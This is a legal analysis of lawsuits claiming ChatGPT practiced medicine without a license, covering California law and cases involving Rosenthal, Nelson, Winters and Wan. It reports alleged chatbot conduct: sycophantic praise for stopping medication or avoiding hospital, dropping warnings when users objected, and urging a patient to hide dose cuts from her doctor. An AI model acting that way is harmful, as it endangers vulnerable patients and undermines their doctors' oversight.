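One is negligence based on breach of a statute, or negligence per se. Someone suing for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if the plaintiff proves four things:

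1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury resulted from the kind of event the statute was designed to prevent.
4. The plaintiff belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it took reasonable care. If it fails, the plaintiff can recover medical costs, other economic losses and compensation for pain and suffering. The plaintiff may also recover punitive damages for malicious or similarly serious misconduct.

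Rosenthal would have difficulty proving that the violation caused the injury. OpenAI could argue that the lack of a license caused no harm, because the same words from a licensed psychiatrist would have had the same effect. Rosenthal could respond that he would have kept taking his medication if he had not received unlicensed advice. That response is most convincing if the advice was bad, so in practice he would need to prove more than the lack of a license.

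The other way is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice that breaks another law counts as "unlawful", so a private plaintiff can rely on a criminal statute that he could not enforce directly. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant engaged in such a practice and that it caused the plaintiff to lose money or property.

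Lines' lawyers put the licensing violation under "unfair" and use "unlawful" for the crime of encouraging suicide. They argue that ChatGPT's answers violate the licensing rule and defeat its purpose. The argument about purpose might survive even if a court decided that the exact terms of section 2052 don't cover software.

The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, such as compensation for hospital bills. A plaintiff can get back money the defendant took from him, and the court can order the defendant to change its conduct. Lines wants his ChatGPT Plus fees for May 2024 to June 2025, which come to about $280 at the usual $20 a month. If Rosenthal used the free version, he may not be able to show the loss of money that the law requires.

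A court order could matter far more than the refund. Lines seeks an order requiring prominent warnings, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. A similar order in Rosenthal's case could change how ChatGPT answers everyone's questions about psychiatric drugs.

### Treatment or information

The best argument that ChatGPT treated Rosenthal is that it allegedly applied medical knowledge to his case and told him what to do. Someone reading a book on bipolar disorder must work out which parts apply to him. ChatGPT can do that for him, using the diagnosis, symptoms and prescriptions he has described, and can revise its advice when he reports a side effect. A psychiatrist does much the same when reviewing a patient's medication.

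OpenAI's usage policy strengthens this argument, because the October 2025 version treats tailored medical advice as requiring a license. OpenAI would have trouble explaining why that requirement applies only to its customers.

The best counterargument is that ChatGPT supplies text in answer to a question, as a search engine or reference book does. It cannot examine anyone or send a prescription to a pharmacy, and the user decides what to do. If giving a personal answer about a drug is a crime, a patient who tells someone on a support forum "I'd come off that if I were you" may be committing one too. Courts have good reason to read a law narrowly when people can be imprisoned under it for what they say.

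Courts have also declined to hold publishers liable for dangerous errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law ruled against two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in it were not a product. However, it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

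The comparison with a book works well for general health information but much less well for tailored advice. Only the logs can show which kind Rosenthal received.

### Dosage, interactions and stopping a drug

The last two elements of negligence per se are similar for all three kinds of advice. Licensing is meant to keep untrained people from harming patients with medical advice, and Rosenthal was a patient seeking it, although his location makes it less clear whether California's law was meant to protect him. The three allegations differ mainly in whether ChatGPT's answer violated section 2052 and whether it caused his illness.

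Choosing a dose for a patient comes closest to "prescribes for" in the statute. OpenAI could argue that prescribing means writing an order for a pharmacist, but the statute also covers anyone who "treats" a condition. If ChatGPT tailored a dose to Rosenthal's symptoms, that would be strong evidence of a violation, while repeating the range on the label would be weak evidence. The plaintiffs in an overdose suit also call ChatGPT's dosing recommendations unlicensed practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. To prove causation, Rosenthal would have to show that he took the dose ChatGPT recommended and that it contributed to his crisis.

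Statements about drug interactions are the weakest basis for a licensing claim. Package leaflets and public databases list interactions, and repeating such a list is hardly treatment, even if one entry is wrong. ChatGPT would come closer to treating the plaintiff if it told him that his own combination was safe to take. He would also have to show that he took the drugs together and that the interaction made him ill. A false statement fits better in an ordinary negligence or product claim, where accuracy matters.

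**Stopping a drug.** Sections 2053.5 and 2053.6, a separate part of the code, help Rosenthal. They let some unlicensed practitioners work legally if they disclose that they are unlicensed and avoid certain acts. LegalFina lists surgery, prescribing certain drugs and treatments with serious health risks among those acts. Tech Justice Law notes in Lines' complaint that the statute also excludes anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed.

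California's legislature thus considered almost exactly what Rosenthal alleges and refused to exempt it. Even without the exemption, a court must find that the advice amounted to practicing medicine before it can find a violation. The word "recommends" may also be hard to apply, since press accounts describe ChatGPT as supporting a decision Rosenthal had made. Replying "Trust yourself" was close to a recommendation if he had asked whether he should stop. If he had already stopped, praise came too late to be a recommendation to stop, though it may have discouraged him from restarting.

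The medical link is more plausible for this allegation than for the other two, because stopping a mood stabilizer can cause a relapse. But OpenAI could argue that he would have stopped anyway. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another October 2026 suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a tapering schedule for her medication. Their licensing allegation is stronger because designing a schedule is easier to call treatment than praising a decision is.

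### Design defect and failure to warn

Plaintiffs usually add product liability claims, which can succeed even if ChatGPT never practiced medicine. Hansen reports in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that Scott Winters is suing for product liability, negligent undertaking, invasion of privacy, and violations of the Unfair Competition Law.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

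A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers the maker knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. Plaintiffs can also bring both claims in negligence, where they must show that the company acted unreasonably.

Both claims require the defect or missing warning to have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The claim generally fails if the same harm would have happened anyway.

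For a design claim, Rosenthal would need to show that a feature of ChatGPT led to the answers he received, that those answers led to his decision, and that his decision led to his time in hospital. OpenAI's account of how training on user approval led to flattery in April 2025 would help with the first step only if the model he used had the same weakness. He would also have to show that a safer design would probably have changed the outcome, for instance because ChatGPT would have told him to call his doctor before he stopped.

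For a warning claim, he has to show that a better warning would have made a difference, but a man entering a manic episode might well have ignored it. Tech Justice Law tries to avoid this problem in Lines' case by arguing that a warning would also have prompted his family and friends to monitor his use. The argument works only for a public warning, because relatives would not see one inside a private chat.

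Plaintiffs can also argue that the lack of a license is part of a design defect. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suicide case in which the parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an "unlicensed confidant/therapist" and to stay engaged with suicidal users.

Courts have not settled whether product liability law applies to chatbots. TNW's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* noted that they had not decided whether a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse. In a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected a free-speech defense, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That early ruling does not bind California courts.

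Even if ChatGPT counts as a product, causation may be the hardest part of these claims to prove. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, a commentator called causation "very attenuated" in a different case against OpenAI. The causal link in Rosenthal's case is more direct if the logs show that ChatGPT endorsed stopping the drug shortly before he stopped taking it.

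### Laws that took effect after 2025

California has passed several laws on chatbots and health advice since Rosenthal began using ChatGPT. Courts presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so.

| Law | In force from | Subject | Does it reach 2025 conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | AI that implies its advice comes from a licensed professional | No |
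| SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | No |
| AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Blaming harm on an AI's autonomy | Possibly |
| AB 1979 | 1 January 2027 | AI in clinics, and the privacy of health chatbots | No |

AB 489 bans words or phrases in an AI system that imply its advice comes from a licensed human. *Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025) makes each use a separate violation and lets licensing boards seek court orders against developers. The law does not expressly give patients a right to sue. Lines bases a negligence per se claim on it, although his suicide attempt was in March 2025, nine months before the law took effect.

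AB 489 could apply to advice Rosenthal received in 2026, but only if ChatGPT implied that a licensed professional was giving it. No press account reports that it did. The California Board of Psychology interprets the law broadly. Its *Legislative Advisory* says even clinical terminology can violate the law if consumers could come to believe that the AI is acting as a licensed provider. Sounding knowledgeable about lithium should not be enough, since the law's text requires ChatGPT to imply that a licensed person is involved.

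SB 243 lets injured people sue, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, according to a California legislative analysis of the bill. ChatGPT might qualify, particularly with memory turned on. But the law's main duties concern suicide, self-harm, minors and telling users that they are talking to an AI. It would be of little help to a 39-year-old asking about his prescription, even if his conversations took place in 2026.

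AB 316 is more useful to Rosenthal. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because it limits what a defendant may argue in court, his lawyers could say that it applies to any pending suit, including one about events in 2025. OpenAI could reply that removing a defense changes the legal consequences of what it did before 2026. The dispute may not matter much, since California courts probably would not have accepted the defense anyway. AB 316 still allows OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT did not cause the injury, and it does not make ChatGPT's answers the practice of medicine.

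The governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, shortly before Rosenthal sued. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars clinics and similar providers from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that requires a license. The law does not ban consumer chatbots from giving medical advice, but it extends the state's medical privacy law to businesses whose chatbots are marketed as supporting health services and use people's health information to do so. This may cover ChatGPT Health.

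Both sides could cite AB 1979 in arguing about section 2052. Rosenthal's lawyers could point out that the legislature assumed AI can do work that requires a license and expected some violations to count as unlicensed practice. OpenAI could answer that lawmakers considered the problem in 2026 and applied the ban to clinics, not to companies that offer chatbots to the public.

The governor vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) wrote that spring that AB 2575 would stop developers from escaping liability by blaming a health worker who failed to override an AI's output. The bill would not have helped a patient like Rosenthal, who had no health worker checking ChatGPT's answers.

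## Three other suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

OpenAI faces at least three other suits in San Francisco over ChatGPT's medical advice, all from 2026. Two concern deaths and one a near-fatal illness. The plaintiffs in all three allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license, which they have yet to prove. The most recent suit is the most similar to Rosenthal's and concerns a woman who died after reducing her epilepsy medication. Some of the woman's chats probably took place after OpenAI revised its rules and safeguards in October 2025.

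### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) gives the fullest account of their complaint.

Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023, mostly for homework. From January 2024 he also asked it whether he could safely take various drugs together, and at first it refused to answer. A screenshot from 9 April 2024 shows one refusal. Five weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the parents allege that the new model answered his questions in more and more detail. By May 2025 it was predicting how a drug would affect someone of his weight. According to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug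 use*, the parents accuse the chatbot of acting as a "drug coach".

On the day Nelson died, ChatGPT warned him that a certain type of mixture stops people breathing. His parents allege that later in the same conversation it recommended a nausea remedy that would produce such a mixture. When he then developed symptoms that can indicate shallow breathing, ChatGPT allegedly offered to troubleshoot further and did not tell him to get medical help.

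His lawyers call the recommendation "unprompted" in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. If the chat log supports that claim, ChatGPT proposed the dangerous step itself. Rosenthal's allegation about his mood stabilizer is weaker in this respect, because he reportedly made the decision and ChatGPT endorsed it.

ChatGPT's early answers to Nelson were refusals, which is not quite the same as deferring to a doctor. His parents link the change to the new model, GPT-4o, but one refusal in April and detailed answers in December don't prove this, because Nelson may have phrased his questions differently. Putting the April question to GPT-4o several times would be a better test.

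The parents blame five features of GPT-4o: memory, humanlike language, sycophancy, a short context window and a tendency to prolong conversations. The context window is the amount of earlier text a model can take into account when it replies. If it is short, the model's old warnings drop out, while recent messages that treat drug use as normal remain. ChatGPT's memory works separately and had allegedly stored that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder, so by the parents' account the model still had this reason for caution after losing its earlier warnings.

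The sycophancy allegation is the most relevant to Rosenthal. According to PPC Land, the parents allege that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position if Nelson showed even mild displeasure with its advice. If so, a user could remove a warning by objecting to it. Nelson also trusted the answers, telling his mother that ChatGPT could draw on the whole internet and so "had to be right". By the end he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

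The parents also object to the Model Spec. They say the version that accompanied GPT-4o instructed the model to "inform", not influence, and to avoid sounding judgmental or preachy, even about drug use. That approach is sensible for a political argument, but it is a poor way to respond to someone about to take a dangerous mixture. But even if the 2024 wording encouraged some of the earlier answers, the alleged advice on Nelson's last day would have broken the Spec's April 2025 rule on immediate physical harm.

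The suit contains nine claims. Four allege defective design and missing warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. The others are unlicensed practice of medicine, violation of the Unfair Competition Law, negligent undertaking, wrongful death, and a survival action for claims Nelson could have brought had he lived. The negligent undertaking claim is against Altman personally. The parents allege that he brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of planned safety testing to about a week.

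Besides damages, the parents want the court to make OpenAI refuse questions about illicit drugs, end conversations during medical crises and add warnings. They also want OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers certify that it is safe. ChatGPT Health did not exist when Nelson died, so this request is meant to protect other people. To support the request, the parents cite the Mount Sinai test of emergency advice, whose headline error rate came from only two illnesses. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all American adults two months after the parents sued.

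### Scott Winters

On 13 July 2025, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs' arteries). His lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, is dated 21 July 2026. He sued the next day, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

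Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, initially for questions about geography, politics and the Bible, and used GPT-4o throughout. His questions about health became more personal that autumn. The complaint gives enough dated exchanges to follow how ChatGPT's references to doctors changed:

| Date | Subject | ChatGPT's reference to medical care |
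|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2024 | Numbness in his thigh | Explained when to seek care and told him to consult a healthcare provider |
| February 2025 | A prostate test result | No referral; offered to help develop a treatment plan |
| 4 June 2025 | Sudden dizziness | Mentioned a neurologist in passing |
| Shortly after 8 June 2025 | Medication for the dizziness | Said drugs could help "with a skilled provider", then that he could probably recover without them |
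| Hours before the embolism | Tenderness in his groin | Said it was probably "not something dangerous" |

Winters' lawyers write that the disclaimers eventually disappeared, but their examples suggest that the references only became weaker and less frequent, since two date from June 2025. The lawyers also chose which exchanges to quote, so the complaint's graph of disclaimers against his use of ChatGPT would be better evidence if it covers every conversation.

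The decline is consistent with OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it could have other causes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in those months and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. The questions also changed, though a man asking about his own sudden dizziness needs a referral more than someone asking about numbness in general.

On 8 June Winters became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. An emergency crew examined him and judged him stable. Once he was home, ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It endorsed his decision to stay in a recliner and told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his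 choice "incredibly brave", the same kind of praise that Rosenthal alleges.

According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT also advised Winters on prescription drugs, including which antidepressant to take, and approved a combination of two drugs with little warning. Rosenthal's case includes similar allegations about drug choice and interactions. But Winters does not say that the drugs caused his embolism, so this advice mainly supports the licensing claim.

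ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner, and his doctors concluded that the clots formed because he moved so little. This is a clearer causal link than Rosenthal has described publicly. OpenAI could reply that he was too dizzy to walk and would have stayed in the chair anyway.

The doctors also thought that earlier, smaller clots might have caused the dizziness. If so, some clots may have formed before ChatGPT told him to rest. That would weaken the claim about immobility but strengthen the claim about discouraging care, because a hospital might have found the clots in June. The emergency crew's assessment helps OpenAI against the second claim, since trained people had seen him and had not taken him to hospital.

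Winters also has medical records from before the suit. One doctor rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis, calling it "self-diagnosed from the internet". Occupational therapists recorded that he had received unreliable information from ChatGPT. These notes show that he was relying on the chatbot at the time, but not whether he would have gone to hospital without it.

Like Rosenthal, Winters alleges that the advice continued after the crisis. On 14 July, the day after the embolism, ChatGPT encouraged him to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation program his doctors recommended. His wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to go. ChatGPT described her advice as "pressure" and said it might not be safe for him.

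#### The rule his lawyers cite

Winters' lawyers cite the October 2025 usage policy as a fundamental change. They say OpenAI had previously barred users from giving other people medical advice through ChatGPT, and the revision also barred them from receiving personalized advice without a professional. The policy's wording, "provision of tailored advice", doesn't clearly cover a patient who only asks. Their reading could also hurt other plaintiffs, because a patient who consulted ChatGPT this way after October 2025 would have broken OpenAI's rules. Winters fell ill three months before the change, so he avoids that problem, but he also cannot argue that anyone broke the new rule in his case, only that OpenAI should have acted sooner.

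The Model Spec would help Winters more. In the Spec's example about dizziness, OpenAI approves a reply that recommends a doctor if the symptom is sudden, frequent or severe, and Winters' dizziness was all three. OpenAI rejects a reply that states a diagnosis as fact, as Winters says ChatGPT did.

His lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because it could make ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison shows that OpenAI can build such a block, but recognizing a medical emergency is harder than recognizing a request for lyrics, because a filter would have to distinguish a man who needs an ambulance from many others with similar symptoms who only stood up too quickly.

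#### His claims and requests

Winters brings eight claims. Seven are the same as those in the Nelson suit, except that he does not bring its wrongful death claim or survival action. The eighth is invasion of privacy under the California constitution. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT violated this right by interfering with his ability to think and decide for himself.

He seeks damages and a long list of court orders. The orders would require OpenAI to end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. OpenAI would also have to pause ChatGPT Health until independent audits find it safe. The refusals would go much further than the Model Spec does, and could block even the answer about dizziness that the Spec approves.

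Some passages in Winters' complaint seem to come from complaints in other cases. His lawyers refer to a "fatal injury" in California and seek damages as "successors-in-interest", but Winters is alive and lives in Florida. They also say ChatGPT Health is built on GPT-4o, while the version the Mount Sinai researchers tested ran on a small GPT-5 model. The lawyers can correct such errors, but the errors weaken the request to pause the product.

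Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents. Because the two cases share lawyers, the similar descriptions of GPT-4o's design in their complaints are not independent evidence. Each case has its own chat logs, which are separate evidence.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her epilepsy medication to zero and hide this from her doctors.

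Wan had had epilepsy since her youth. Around 2021 her medication became less effective and she began having seizures almost every day, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026). She took disability leave from Amazon and spent most of her time at home. She started using ChatGPT in 2023, told it that she saw it "as a friend", and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The conversations were in Chinese.

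The most detailed exchange reported in the press concerns a different drug, an antidepressant. ChatGPT helped Wan write to her doctor to ask for a lower dose. She also asked whether they could cut the pills themselves "without telling the doctor", and it replied "yes, you can absolutely do that." It presented this as a common practice with a technical-sounding name, which several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard.

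The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that ChatGPT later reassured her about warning signs while she was reducing the epilepsy drug. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her final dose was zero, according to the complaint, while The Straits Times describes a reduction toward zero.

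The coverage does not describe ChatGPT deferring to Wan's doctors at first and later stopping. The letters to her doctor show that it sometimes worked through them. Encouraging secrecy is worse than leaving out a disclaimer, because it prevents a doctor from noticing the mistake. If Wan's doctor had known about the reduction, they might have reversed it in a single appointment.

The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, Colliander reports, citing the family's law firm. Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. It can happen to people who take their medication, though uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. OpenAI could argue that Wan was already in danger because she had been having seizures almost every day for years. Her parents could reply that this made any further loss of protection more dangerous.

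Their claims include product liability, and they allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for the reduction, according to Law360. The coverage does not include the relief they seek or any OpenAI rule or test that they say ChatGPT failed. The most obvious rule for them to cite is the Model Spec's rule against definitive advice that needs a licensed professional. The Model Spec's October 2025 section on respecting users' "real-world ties" might also apply if ChatGPT's support replaced contact with her doctors.

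### How the three suits compare with Rosenthal's

| Person | Dates of the chats | Model | Kind of advice | Was a doctor already involved? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Rosenthal | From June 2025 | Not reported | Choosing psychiatric drugs and doses; support for stopping a mood stabilizer | Yes, his doctor had prescribed it | Several weeks in psychiatric care in 2025 |
| Sam Nelson | Drug questions from January 2024 to 31 May 2025 | An earlier model, then GPT-4o | Taking drugs together | Not reported | Died on 31 May 2025 |
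| Scott Winters | June 2024 to July 2025 | GPT-4o | Diagnosis, rest at home and medication | Yes, for earlier conditions; an emergency crew also examined him | Survived an embolism on 13 July 2025 |
| Bowen Wan | From 2023; dates of the epilepsy advice not reported | Not reported | Reducing prescribed medication and hiding it from doctors | Yes, she had a prescription | Died in February 2026 |

Wan's case is the closest to Rosenthal's. Both were taking a prescribed drug that protects patients even when they feel well. Both allegedly used ChatGPT heavily, and it allegedly supported their decisions to stop taking the drug. The allegation about Wan goes further because ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule rather than only agreeing with a decision. Both also reportedly lived in Washington state, so OpenAI could argue in both cases that California's licensing law does not apply. That argument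 would be weaker against Nelson's parents, because he studied and died in California.

Winters' case is more useful for the allegation that ChatGPT praised people for ignoring medical advice, because it includes dated quotations, which Rosenthal's public account lacks. The medical facts in Nelson's case are less similar to Rosenthal's, since no report mentions ChatGPT persuading him to abandon a doctor's treatment plan. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, has a medical history closer to Rosenthal's, but his suit is more about ChatGPT reinforcing his delusions than about medical advice, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

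### Whether Wan's chats came after October 2025

Nelson died and Winters fell ill before OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025 and its usage policy on 29 October, so neither case can show whether those changes worked. Rosenthal's may not either, because he may have stopped taking his mood stabilizer as early as that summer.

Wan died at least three months after the new policy took effect. Her parents' account implies that she was reducing her medication, or had recently stopped it, when she died, so at least some of the advice probably came after October. But no published account dates the first conversation about the epilepsy drug, and a slow reduction could have begun earlier. The exact dates will have to come from her chat logs.

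If ChatGPT designed the schedule in November or later, it gave the kind of advice that OpenAI's policy allowed only when a licensed professional was involved. Even if nobody broke the policy, this would be strong evidence that the new wording did little to stop ChatGPT from giving such advice. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that the model's behavior had not changed.

The suit could also test the October safeguards, particularly those against emotional reliance, the area where OpenAI's updated model scored highest. The woman sends the chatbot more than 1,500 messages a week, or over 200 a day, calls it a friend, and hides her medication changes from her doctor. She seems to be the kind of user OpenAI had in mind. Her case would also raise the question of whether the safeguards work as well in Chinese.

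Which model Wan used matters as much as the date. A free user in December would normally have reached GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, but subscribers could still choose GPT-4o until 13 February 2026. If Wan was using GPT-4o, she depended on OpenAI's router to send sensitive messages to a newer model, and it might not have classified a calm question about reducing a prescription as sensitive.

OpenAI trained the October model to recognize mania but published no results on epilepsy medication. Rosenthal's chats would test that training more directly than Wan's if he asked about his medication after 3 October and showed signs of mania. If he asked before then, Wan's chats are the better evidence of whether the October changes protected patients who wanted to stop a prescribed drug.

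## OpenAI's answer in public and in court

As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not known to have commented on Rosenthal's suit or responded to it in court. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served, though extensions are common. OpenAI's statements and filings in similar cases suggest how it will defend this one.

### What OpenAI has said about other suits

In July 2026, after Scott Winters sued, OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News in a statement that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that people should never use it in place of professional care or a diagnosis. He added that AI can help people find clearer answers and prepare for appointments. He said that blaming chatbots alone for mishaps in one's own care was misguided and could keep people from useful tools. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) reproduces the statement.

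The first point doesn't answer Winters and Rosenthal's accusation, which is that ChatGPT did a doctor's work, not that OpenAI passes it off as a doctor. Someone can violate California's licensing law without falsely claiming to be a doctor. Pusateri's warning to users also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, by Winters' account, diagnosed him and praised him for staying away from the hospital.

The word "alone" weakens the last point as a legal defense. A plaintiff has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, so OpenAI could be liable even if Pusateri is right that other things contributed.

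Pusateri also noted that OpenAI's terms address the limits of ChatGPT's medical use, according to Quartz (2026). But a user may accept the terms months before asking about a drug. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recommends that companies keep warnings about these limits visible throughout health conversations. Winters alleges that the warnings in his chats faded.

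After Sam Nelson's parents sued over his overdose, OpenAI's Pusateri said Nelson's exchanges took place on an outdated version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. Futurism identifies the model as GPT-4o. The model's withdrawal helps OpenAI oppose a court order, because a judge has less reason to restrict a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. It does not answer the claim for damages, which depends on what the model did in 2025.

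GPT-4o's retirement might help the parents. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not cover strict liability claims. The parents could therefore offer the retirement as evidence of a defective design, but it would carry little weight unless OpenAI retired the model for safety reasons.

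OpenAI could say the same about Rosenthal's 2025 chats if he used GPT-4o or the original GPT-5, both of which it retired in February 2026, but not about advice he received later from a model that is still available.

In response to Winters, OpenAI also said that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs professional care, EMARKETER reports. The company's October 2025 tests support this for mania and suicidal thoughts, but they did not measure advice about stopping a prescribed drug. The improvement is also some evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer model earlier. OpenAI's argument would be weaker still against the parents of Bowen Wan, because Wan, who died in February 2026, may have been using one of the newer models.

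OpenAI's statement about Jacob Irwin concerns a crisis more like Rosenthal's. Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional, came to believe that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people toward real-world support, Good Morning America reported. But by OpenAI's own account, its safeguards that summer focused on self-harm and could miss signs of mania.

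### The answer in the Raine case

The most detailed public version of OpenAI's legal defense comes from a lawsuit over a suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. On 25 November, OpenAI filed its answer, the document in which a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defenses.

OpenAI told the court that a full reading of Raine's chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said Raine had written in the chats that he reached out to people around him and they ignored him, Insurance Journal (2025) reports.

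The family alleges that ChatGPT also helped Raine plan his death and offered to help him write a suicide note. If so, the number of referrals is weak evidence in OpenAI's defense, because a user can receive 100 good answers and still be harmed by a later one. OpenAI could similarly search Rosenthal's logs and count the times ChatGPT suggested that he call his doctor. If ChatGPT told him to call in June and July but congratulated him in August on stopping, the August reply would matter most.

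OpenAI also pointed to Raine's earlier illness. Bloomberg Law reports that he had told ChatGPT he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. OpenAI could make a similar argument about Rosenthal, who reportedly also had a psychiatric history.

Earlier illness is not a complete defense in California. A defendant is responsible for the harm it causes to an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthier person would have been unhurt. But it pays only for the additional harm it caused. If experts agreed that Rosenthal would have spent two weeks in hospital anyway and ChatGPT's advice extended the stay to six, he could recover damages for the additional four. His lawyers would also argue that OpenAI should have expected vulnerable users, and could cite the company's own estimate of how many users show possible signs of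 psychosis or mania.

### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its policies prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer. He said OpenAI was blaming Raine for engaging with ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

In a California product liability case, misuse defeats the whole claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. If a jury set Rosenthal's losses at $500,000 and found him 40% at fault for relying on a chatbot over his doctor, he would receive $300,000.

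This defense is harder to use against Rosenthal than against Raine. OpenAI had an explicit rule about self-harm, but its usage policies did not clearly forbid a patient from asking about his own prescription. OpenAI could still rely on its terms of use, under which users agree not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. But it cannot plausibly call medical questions unforeseeable when it says hundreds of millions of people ask them every week.

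A jury might also excuse some of Rosenthal's reliance on the advice if he was already manic. That would help him on fault but hurt him on causation, because it would suggest that the episode began before he received the advice.

### Section 230 and free speech

In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a stranger on a forum tells a man to quit lithium, the law generally protects the company that runs the forum. It does not protect the company for content it helped create or develop.

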